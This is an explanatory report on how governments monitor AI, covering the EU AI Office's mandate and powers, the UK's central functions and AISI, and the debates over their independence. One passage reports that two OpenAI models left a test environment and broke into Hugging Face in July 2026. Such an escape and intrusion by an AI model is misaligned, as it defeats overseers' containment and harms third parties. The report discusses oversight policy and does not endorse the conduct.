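# Government offices that monitor AI: the EU AI Office, the UK central functions and how they gather information

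## Why governments want a central body to monitor AI

Since 2021, several governments have proposed or set up a central office to monitor artificial intelligence. Such an office collects information about AI models and the harm they do or might do. It may also check whether the government's AI rules are working. The two main cases are the EU and the UK. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. In 2023, the UK government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators and add "central functions" to serve them all. Later that year, it founded a body of scientists, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test advanced models.

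Governments want a central body to monitor AI because they know far less about AI models than the companies that make them, and because no single regulator's field covers all of AI.

### What companies know and governments do not

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly do not, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report says companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this information, such as protecting trade secrets and the model's security. But withholding details of training data can also hide the use of unlicensed material, and it makes auditors' work harder because the data shape what a model can do. For example, researchers have kept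 models from learning about biological threats by filtering their training data.

Outsiders cannot learn what the companies know by training leading models themselves, because each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so a government that studies only the products on the market misses the most capable models.

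The law can make this worse. A regulator cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that results. Whether a law covers a system may depend on its capabilities, its uses or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law covers the system.

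After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Even with better information about AI, someone would need to be responsible for it. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that set out the UK government's plan, describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose uses cut across regulators' remits, under "a complex patchwork of legal requirements". If a shop installs cameras that recognise faces, for example, the data protection regulator has an interest in the images, and the equality regulator in whether the system misidentifies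 some groups more than others, but neither has the job of noticing that the same software is spreading through schools and stadiums.

Three years later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached much the same conclusion, that many regulators deal with some harms from AI and no single body coordinates them. The government had feared that inconsistent rules would put businesses off AI, so an office built for its purpose would count costs and delays. The committee feared instead that people harmed by AI would have nowhere to go, and an office built to address that would count injuries.

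### The 2021 proposal for public measurement

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early and detailed case for a public monitoring system. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and so belonged to the industry that governments would be monitoring.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments use inflation figures to run the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no comparable statistics for AI. Governments relied instead on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments unprepared, even though the research behind both had been under way for over a decade. Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and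 monitoring as doing so continually to detect changes. They wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and the research that produces new capabilities.

For monitoring systems already in use, Whittlestone and Clark took face recognition testing as their model. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial products and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found significant differences between demographic groups and published a further 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Each study tested products at one point in time, but companies keep changing them. Whittlestone and Clark argued that if governments ran such tests continuously, policymakers could spot systems that failed a known standard, and companies would have a reason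 to fix disparities before they caused bad publicity.

For research, they proposed using tests that scientists already share. ImageNet is a large set of labelled pictures on which developers compare vision systems. ImageNet-A contains images that are especially hard for these systems to classify, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other renderings of familiar things. If scores rise on ImageNet but lag on the other two, vision systems are improving faster in accuracy than in robustness, and a government could direct more research money to robustness.

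Tracking computing power was meant to give early warning of powerful new AI systems. Analysts can use a published paper to estimate how much computation a model took. Language models built with more computation have greater potential for both benefit and harm, so the organisations using the most computation are the most likely to produce the next powerful system.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments choose the questions and control the core datasets and tools, while contracting out some of the work to universities, institutes or companies. They argued that findings were more likely to inform decisions if the people measuring AI worked closely with the people making policy, and that the work would help civil servants understand the technology. They warned that a government might fund a "measurement body" that never connects to the departments that need its findings. To avoid that,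 they advised starting with small pilots, each with a clear client inside government. Their suggestions included a national record of harm from AI and a project to track who controls the talent, computing power and data.

Without such a system, they predicted, companies would deploy technology that harmed others and governments would lack the tools to respond. The information gap would widen until an unpleasant surprise led to hurried, badly informed laws. Meanwhile, industry would fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests. What Bengio and colleagues report about internal models supports the prediction about the gap.

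A footnote in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal limits monitoring to what is commercially available, and says governments would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. Elsewhere, Whittlestone and Clark allow that companies might share confidential information about security threats. The limit keeps the scheme cheap and uncontroversial, but it leaves out models that nobody can buy yet and training runs that no paper describes. The EU has since gone beyond this limit by law, and the UK has done so by agreement with the companies.

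### Why the timing of knowledge matters

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, asks whether governments that one day wanted to restrain AI development would still be able to. The paper explains why a government might need to know early on what is happening inside companies.

Governments want to know about AI models before they are released because restraint is much easier before a training run than after it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The finished model can run on a few chips and is easy to copy, since the weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up the model) come to about one terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. A government that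 first hears of a capability at a product launch has therefore missed the easiest time to act.

At a minimum, Barnett wants mandatory reports from companies on their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for employees who are whistleblowers. Further options are outside audits, staff interviews and inspectors based permanently inside the companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Barnett thinks progress towards AI that can automate AI research deserves particular attention because such a system could quickly produce more dangerous successors.

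The point about timing applies to any government that might want to attach conditions to a model before release, even one that does not expect a catastrophe. Turning information into a decision is harder, as Barnett acknowledges. Tests often miss important capabilities, nobody can reliably turn a test score into a level of risk, and there may be no visible sign that a point of no return is near. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. Bengio and colleagues treat the same uncertainty as an "evidence dilemma", because early action can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. At best, a monitoring office shortens the wait for evidence without resolving the dilemma.

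### Watching AI, watching the rules, and the power to compel

"Monitoring" can mean tracking AI itself, including what models can do, where people use them and what goes wrong. It can also mean checking whether people follow the rules, whether the rules reduce harm and what they cost. The UK white paper listed these as separate tasks. Government would assess and monitor AI risks across the economy, and would also monitor and evaluate its own regulatory framework, including the effect on innovation.

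Monitoring AI and monitoring the rules need different evidence. An office can learn about AI from model tests and incident reports, but to learn about the rules it needs figures from regulators and accounts from the businesses that have to comply. It could know how good the latest models are at hacking without knowing whether a regulator's guidance had changed any company's behaviour. In the British plan, monitoring the rules would also help decide whether regulators were given a new legal duty. Ministers expected to require them to have regard to a set of AI principles, but said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

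A regulator can compel companies to act, whereas a monitor only gathers information and reports it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. MPs made the same point in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI's record is good evidence that a monitor without legal powers can do useful work while companies cooperate, but it is not evidence of what would happen if one refused.

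Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents and answers from providers, the AI Act's word for companies that develop a model and put it on the market. It can also evaluate a model and require access to do so. Besides these powers to obtain information, the Act grants powers over conduct. The Office can order corrective measures, and the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A country could in principle give a monitor only the powers to obtain information, so that companies could not refuse its requests but it could not control their conduct. In 2023 the British government wanted neither kind of power for its central functions. It ruled out a new AI regulator and argued that rigid legal requirements could hold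 back innovation.

### The institutions involved

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt those laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, including "high-risk" ones in fields such as employment or medical devices. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single contact point, although this was due in August 2025. Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

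The UK has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing law to AI within their own fields. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearing *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) brought together three of them: Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an academic assessment of the white paper, acknowledged that sector regulators could produce rules that suit each context. The central functions were meant to provide the view across sectors that these regulators lack.

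### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **August 2021:** Whittlestone and Clark publish their proposal.
- **March 2023:** The UK government publishes its white paper.
- **June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts a draft of the AI Act with an independent AI Office.
- **November 2023:** The UK sets up the AI Safety Institute, which it renames the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
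- **January 2024:** The Commission decides to create the AI Office within its own structure.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, a year before the Commission can enforce them.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers take effect.
- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
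- **11 September 2026:** After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman says that it could in extreme cases recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- **14 September 2026:** The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a new regulator in the UK.
- **12 October 2026:** The UK government announces in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it will examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
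- **Mid-October 2026:** The government tables a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.
- **18 November 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes a list of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, among them the lack of statutory powers for access to models.

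## The EU AI Office: legal form and mandate

The European Union's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, so the Office has no legal existence of its own and every mention of it in the Act means the Commission. A formal demand from the Office is therefore a demand from the Commission, and a company that wants to contest it has to take the Commission to court. Under Article 64 of the Act, the Commission develops its expertise in AI through the Office.

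The EU considered two other designs first. In 2021 the Commission proposed an advisory board of national authorities, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for an independent body. The choice of design affected who would set the Office's priorities and whether it could make a company answer its questions.

### The advisory board of 2021

The European Commission's original proposal left enforcement to the member states. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* described a system of national authorities "building on already existing structures", with a European Artificial Intelligence Board to help them cooperate.

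Kilian Gross, a Commission official, presented the details to national delegates that October in *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021). Each country would choose a national supervisory authority. Authorities policing the market could see the data behind an AI system and, if they gave reasons, its source code. If a developer failed to fix a system that broke the rules, the authority could withdraw it from the national market. Other countries would then have three months to object. If none did, they would have to restrict the system too. If one did, the Commission would have to settle the matter within nine months of hearing about the restriction.

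The Board would have had little independence. Its members were to be the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission would chair the Board, convene its meetings, prepare the agenda and provide the secretariat. The Board's rules of procedure would also need the Commission's consent. The Board could share expertise and issue opinions, but it would have no power over companies.

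This plan included little monitoring. The Board was to contribute to guidance and analysis on "emerging AI issues", and Gross said the Commission also intended to set up an expert group, which was not in the proposal. Nobody at EU level had the job of supervising general-purpose models, and ChatGPT would not be released for more than a year.

### The Parliament's independent office

In early 2023 Brando Benifei and the Parliament's other lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a plan to replace the Board with an AI Office. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, the Office would have been a little less than a full EU agency. Conservative members had earlier resisted an AI agency because of its cost. The Office's one real power would have been to issue a binding decision within three months when national authorities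 had a serious disagreement over which of them should handle a case.

The amendments of 14 June 2023, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal the following January, made the Office "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, which would have let it sign contracts and go to court in its own name. They also promised it adequate money and staff. But they removed the binding decision, so the Office would only mediate between authorities that disagreed.

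A management board would run the Office. Each country's supervisory authority would have one vote on it. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights would have seats but no votes. The board would adopt the budget and appoint the executive director, whom it could also dismiss. Strategic decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The director could not seek or take instructions from any government or other body, and would have to report to the Parliament or the Council on request.

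These rules protected the Office from the Commission and from companies, whose interests board members could not share. The Office was still not independent of the member states, because national authorities held every vote.

Article 56b gave the Office 19 tasks. Most were about coordination, such as organising joint investigations, giving opinions on technical standards and helping countries set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. A few came close to the continuous public measurement that Whittlestone and Clark had proposed. The Office would:

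- hold regular talks with developers of foundation models, the drafts' name for general-purpose models, about whether they complied with the law;
- issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run", and record and monitor the known ones;
- publish an annual report on the development, spread and use of foundation models, with policy options;
- publish another annual report on how the law was working, including a review of serious incidents.

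But the list did not include the power to demand documents from developers, test their models without their consent or fine them. The Office would have recorded only "known" training runs, and nothing on the list would have required companies to disclose others.

*Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, described the proposed Office as an advisory and coordination body. The Parliament's text gave the tougher powers to national authorities, which could inspect high-risk systems without warning and demand trained models as well as data. The Parliament wanted one main authority in each country. Brookings thought such an authority could more easily recruit specialists and work with its counterparts abroad, but would be cut off from the regulators who understood fields such as hiring or education.

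### The Commission's office

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act had passed. Negotiators reached a political deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) came a day after the Official Journal published the Parliament's version of the Act, and it took effect on 21 February. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the final Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May.

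The Decision placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission department for digital policy. The Office works under the department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal procedures. DG CNECT was to supply the first officials, either from its existing AI staff or by moving people from other jobs. The Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund, paid for other staff and for operations.

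| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Commission Decision and final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent EU body with legal personality | Part of DG CNECT, without legal personality |
| Control | Management board on which only national authorities vote | The Commission, through DG CNECT's management plan |
| Resources | Its own budget and a promise of adequate funding | Staff and money moved from existing Commission work |
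| General-purpose models | Monitoring and regular talks with developers | Supervision, model evaluations and investigations, backed by the Commission's power to fine |
| Large training runs | Guidelines on what counts as large and a record of known runs | A compute threshold for systemic risk, but no task of recording runs in the Decision |
| Reporting | Annual reports on foundation models and on the law | Monitoring of markets and technologies, and reports on the law, with no annual deadline in the Decision |
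| Disputes between national authorities | Mediation | No task of mediation in the Decision |
| Promotion of AI | Public awareness, AI literacy and help with sandboxes | Support for faster development and use of AI, and for EU competitiveness |

The Office has kept much of its coordinating work. It helps national authorities exchange information, supports regulatory sandboxes, prepares guidance, consults outside experts and works with other countries.

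The Office mainly gained authority over general-purpose models. Under the Decision, it develops methods for testing these models, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches. It can draw on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Recital 164* of the European Union's AI Act adds that the Office should be able to take the action it needs to monitor whether providers comply. The Commission backs this work with its enforcement powers.

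Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the Office prepares binding decisions but the Commission formally takes them. The difference may matter little to a company facing a fine. It matters more inside the Commission, because the people who know most about a model do not have the final say.

The main loss for monitoring was the record of large training runs. Part of the idea remains in the final Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But this threshold only determines which providers have extra duties. A record of runs, together with an annual report, could have shown the public how quickly training was growing and who was doing it. Novelli and colleagues also warned that the threshold was quickly becoming outdated because smaller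 models were becoming more capable.

The Office's direct accountability to the Parliament and the Council also disappeared. The Commission answers to the Parliament, but for its work as a whole. The EU's law on public access to documents still covers the Office, as the Parliament had wanted, because it covers the Commission.

### The Board, the advisory forum and national authorities

The Parliament had wanted the Office to replace the Board, but the final version of the European Union's AI Act kept both. Each member state has one representative on the Board, and under Article 65 one of them chairs it. The Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and convenes meetings when the chair asks. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission would have chaired the Board. The final Act gave that role to the member states and gave the Commission direct authority over general-purpose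 models.

The Board advises the Commission and the member states and tries to get national authorities to apply the Act consistently, but it cannot overrule them. EU data protection law gives a similar board the power to settle disputes between national regulators. Novelli and colleagues call that power critical in disputes over how Ireland's regulator treated the big technology companies based there. They fear that without an equivalent power for AI, a government could interpret the Act's limits on biometric surveillance loosely and use the technology to stifle protest.

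The advisory forum gives the Board and the Commission the views of companies, start-ups, civil society and academics. The scientific panel mainly advises the Office and national authorities on technical questions. Novelli and colleagues understand why member states need a Board, but doubt that the forum and the panel need to be separate bodies.

A single case can involve both the Office and a national authority. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model and an unrelated firm uses it to build a tool for screening job applicants. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the tool. If the tool rejects women unfairly, the national authority may be the first to receive evidence of a problem that originates in the model. To address such cases, the Decision gives the Office the task of helping authorities share information, particularly when a general-purpose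 model becomes part of a high-risk system.

### How the 2026 Omnibus widened the Office's powers

The Office received its legal powers in stages. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the governance chapter and the providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025. The power to enforce those duties followed a year later, when the Office had existed for almost two and a half years.

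On the same day, 2 August 2026, the Office also gained wider authority over finished AI products under a law called the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Digital Policy Alert's timeline dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July and the start of the Office's new authority to 2 August.

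The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products people can use, such as chatbots. The Office already had authority over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, extends Article 75 to cases where two companies in the same group developed them. If a parent company trains a model and its subsidiary builds a chatbot on it, the Office now supervises the chatbot.

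The new Article 75 also covers AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It covers these systems regardless of who made the model. The Commission already supervises such platforms, and legislators wanted it to apply the two laws consistently.

The Office's competence over all these systems is exclusive, so national authorities cannot run cases of their own against the providers. But for systems built on a group's own model there are exceptions:

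- AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain AI systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
- AI for the administration of justice.

Organisations that only use a system also stay under national supervision, unless they belong to the provider's corporate group. If a bank's staff use a chatbot from an unrelated developer, the Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the bank's use of the chatbot.

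A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Before it takes a system off a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

The Omnibus also gave the Office stronger powers to investigate AI systems. It can order a company to preserve documents and explain how a system works. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A national court may have to authorise entry. The court can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but it cannot question whether the inspection is needed. If a company still refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the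 company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

These powers have two limits that matter for the most capable models. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and several leading developers are based in the United States. The new inspection powers are also limited to AI systems, while the Office supervises the models themselves under other articles of the Act. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the rules for models, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot might help the Office supervise the model inside it.

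For now, the Office has few rules to enforce against these systems. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, its work on AI systems mostly concerns banned practices and transparency, including the labelling of AI-generated content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if the developer has failed to take reasonable precautions. If an image generator on a very large platform breaks this rule, the AI Office is responsible for the case.

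The wider mandate needs more staff. Novelli and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the Act required member states to give their authorities adequate resources but had no similar provision for the Office. The Omnibus adds one, and according to its preamble the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This provision is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still depends on the EU's annual budget. The Office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but only after it has paid for the investigation.

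### Should the Office be independent?

The case for an independent agency is mainly about control. DG CNECT's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources, and Novelli and colleagues found no provision in the Act or the Decision setting out how much autonomy the Office has. They also worried that outsiders may be unable to see what the Office advises the Commission on rules that bind the whole EU, or which experts influenced that advice, which makes decisions harder to challenge. Under the Parliament's plan, the Office would have published its own annual reports, and its director would have answered questions from legislators.

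An agency might not have been as independent of the Commission as its supporters hoped. Novelli and colleagues cite research showing that most EU agencies keep close ties to the Commission department that covers their field. They compare a Commission department, an agency and a mixture of both, and favour the mixture, in which a department would keep some of the work and one or more agencies would do the rest at arm's length. This would leave the Commission in charge of policy while protecting some of the experts from its influence. But information would have to cross another institutional boundary, in a system that already has a Board, a forum, a panel and authorities in 27 countries.

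A Commission department was faster to set up. The Commission could create the Office by its own decision, whereas the Parliament's version could not have existed until the Act was law, and would then have needed a management board, a director and a budget. The Commission reassigned existing staff, which allowed preparation to begin early and also answered the complaint about cost, at least at first.

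The Commission also had experience of enforcing rules against the same companies, because it already supervised large platforms under the Digital Services Act and could regulate the most powerful ones under the Digital Markets Act. The Decision required the Office to coordinate its work with enforcement of both Acts. A new agency would have had to build these relationships while it was still hiring.

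The Office in the Parliament's text was independent, but it could not force developers of general-purpose models to give it information. The Commission's Office can make legally binding demands for information, though it is not independent. The second design is better for finding out what is happening inside companies, because an office that companies can ignore learns only what they want it to know. An independent agency with the Commission's powers might have been better still, but neither text included one.

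A department's weakness is more likely to appear when enforcement conflicts with another of the Commission's goals. The Decision built one such conflict into the Office, which must enforce the Act but also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's economic growth. The Office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. Two units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have names that refer to rules or safety. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good and health. Enforcement is therefore only part of the Office's job, though the unit names do not show how many people work on it.

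The two roles can conflict. Novelli and colleagues imagine a healthcare AI system that uses sensitive personal data. The AI Office might emphasize the system's potential benefits to patients, while data protection authorities might insist on strict limits. In that example a separate body defends the limits, but the Office has to weigh both sides itself when it decides whether a general-purpose model is safe enough.

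Combining the roles can reasonably be defended, because technical experts are scarce and people who help companies build AI learn how it works, which is useful to an investigator. The Parliament's Office would also have had a mixed role, since it was to help with sandboxes, raise awareness of AI's benefits and study Europe's competitiveness. But it had no duty to speed up the use of AI, so a slower launch would not have counted against it.

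The Omnibus brought the two roles closer together. The Office may now run an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises, so it could help a company develop a product that the Office later has to investigate. It is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, although the Commission has to delegate the checks to outside certification bodies. If such a system caused harm, an investigation could expose a failure in a process the Office was responsible for.

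The Omnibus provides some protection against hidden favouritism. When the Office investigates an AI system, it must publish any decision that finds a breach, accepts a company's promises or closes the proceedings, so outsiders can compare how it treats different companies. It does not have to publish a decision not to open an investigation, even if a national authority asked for one and received the reasons for the refusal.

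## The UK central functions: the 2023 plan and what was built

In March 2023, three months before the European Parliament voted for an independent AI Office, the British government published a white paper that proposed regulating AI without creating a new regulator. The government would not introduce an AI law at first. Existing regulators would apply five shared principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest harmful decisions and get redress. Central government would take on the work that no single regulator could do.

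In 2022 the UK government had first suggested only light coordination between regulators, but many respondents wanted stronger central coordination. Businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, said that better coordination would give them more certainty. The white paper gives the example of an imaginary insurer that delays an AI product because it cannot work out how to comply with the rules. Under the plan, the regulators for data protection, equality and finance could write joint guidance for such a firm.

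Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers. Regulators cannot adapt that system to self-driving software on their own, even with joint guidance, so someone in government has to notice the gap and change the law.

Ministers were putting off legislation until they had better evidence, which they expected the central functions to supply through monitoring. Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, promised "a real time assessment" of how the framework was performing. Without that assessment, a later government would be little better placed than they were to decide whether Britain needed an AI law.

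### The seven functions

The UK government listed seven functions and gave a reason for carrying out each one centrally.

| Function | What government would do | Why centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Measure whether the framework reduces risk and supports innovation, and advise ministers on changes | Only a central view can show whether the regime as a whole is meeting its aims |
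| Coherent use of the principles | Guide regulators, and look for conflicts between them and gaps in their powers | Businesses that answer to several regulators need consistent interpretations |
| Cross-sector risk assessment | Keep a register of AI risks and clarify who is responsible for new ones | A risk without an obvious home could fall between regulators |
| Support for innovators | Help firms through the rules, including in a sandbox run by several regulators | Lessons from the sandbox could feed directly into the framework |
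| Education and awareness | Give guidance to businesses and the public | Useful guidance has to take account of all the regulators' rules |
| Horizon scanning | Look for new trends with researchers and industry | Some developments cut across regulators' fields or fall in the gaps between them |
| International interoperability | Compare UK rules and standards with those of other countries | The comparison has to cover the whole UK framework |

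Three of the seven functions (evaluation, risk assessment and horizon scanning) are monitoring in the ordinary sense. The others could still produce information. A sandbox, for instance, shows officials where the rules confuse companies or keep a safe product off the market.

The central team would have no legal power to demand information, so it would rely on what regulators, companies, academics and campaigners chose to supply. The government also promised not to undermine regulators' independence. If the team found a serious risk that no regulator covered, it could propose a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit, but ministers or Parliament would have to carry it out.

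### Government or an independent body?

Britain already had a group that coordinated some of its regulators, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It started in 2020 as a voluntary forum, according to *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The DRCF's four members regulate competition, financial services, data protection and communications. By 2023 it was scanning for future technologies and had published papers on how to audit algorithms.

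The UK government praised the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) but decided it was not enough, because it was not designed to carry out all seven functions or put the AI framework into practice. The regulators of medicines, workplace safety and schools all have to deal with AI, but none of them belongs to the forum. The government said it would look into whether existing forums could expand to include every regulator involved, or whether something new was needed.

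In the meantime, the government would run the functions itself. It would use work that other organisations were already doing and build only what was missing, such as the ability to evaluate the framework as a whole. Ministers said this suited their plan to adjust the framework as they learned, because it let them review the entire system. They acknowledged that independent delivery might have advantages in the longer term, and promised to consider whether a government unit or an independent body would do the job better.

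Whether a central function should sit inside government or be independent may depend on the function. A risk assessment team benefits from being close to ministers, who can change a regulator's remit or introduce a law. The case for independence is stronger for evaluation, because a department that measures the success of its own policy has an obvious reason to choose measures that make the policy look good. The science and technology department was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict between promoting AI and enforcing the rules, but it at least has a legal mandate that outsiders can hold it to.

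### The response of February 2024

The UK government received 409 written responses to the white paper and spoke to another 364 people at workshops and meetings. It reported in February 2024 that nearly all respondents supported central delivery of the functions. Nearly all also agreed that government was best placed to provide oversight while regulators applied the principles.

Respondents agreed less on the details. About a quarter thought government should deliver one or more of the functions, while around a third said regulators should. Some wanted an independent body or a basis in law. Others asked the government to build the risk function first. Half thought the plan struck the right balance between innovation and risk, but more than a third disagreed. Some of those who disagreed thought the focus on growth would draw attention away from problems such as discrimination.

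By then the government had recruited a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to monitor risks across the economy. The team included people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. It would also judge how well government and regulators were dealing with the risks it found. Officials were already talking about a single "central function" that would combine this work with the coordination of regulators.

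The main new funding was £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools. It replaced the white paper's idea of a pool of AI experts that any regulator could draw on. Most respondents had favoured the pool, but the government concluded from talking to regulators that they needed skills specific to their own fields and that separate support would better protect their independence. The sum was modest, at about £700,000 each if split equally among the 14 bodies the government had asked to explain their approach to AI by 30 April 2024.

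The pool might have suited small regulators better. A regulator that cannot afford its own machine learning specialist could have borrowed one for an investigation, whereas a regulator given a grant still has to compete with technology companies for staff. The government partly addressed this by saying it intended the fund particularly for regulators with less AI expertise.

The rest of the plan had a tight timetable. In spring 2024 the government would:

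- set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators;
- consult selected organisations on how to evaluate the framework, including which measures and data to use;
- begin similar discussions about the risk register, which it wanted to become "a single source of truth on AI risks";
- launch a pilot advice service for companies, which the DRCF would run.

Officials had already issued initial guidance to regulators on how to apply the principles and planned to expand it by the summer. The list of next steps for 2024 did not include the promised choice between a government unit and an independent body, and the government repeated only that it would deliver the central function "initially".

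### What was delivered and what was dropped

A general election in July 2024 interrupted this timetable, and Labour replaced the Conservatives. The new government continued to rely on existing regulators. According to *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, whereas Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote AI innovation in their sectors.

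The advice service is the clearest example of the government delivering what it promised. Companies could ask the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub a question that involved more than one regulator and get a free, informal answer. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) summarises the lessons the DRCF published in October 2025, including its conclusion that such a hub could be of significant value to both innovators and regulators. The DRCF was assessing its own project, so this is only moderate evidence that the service worked.

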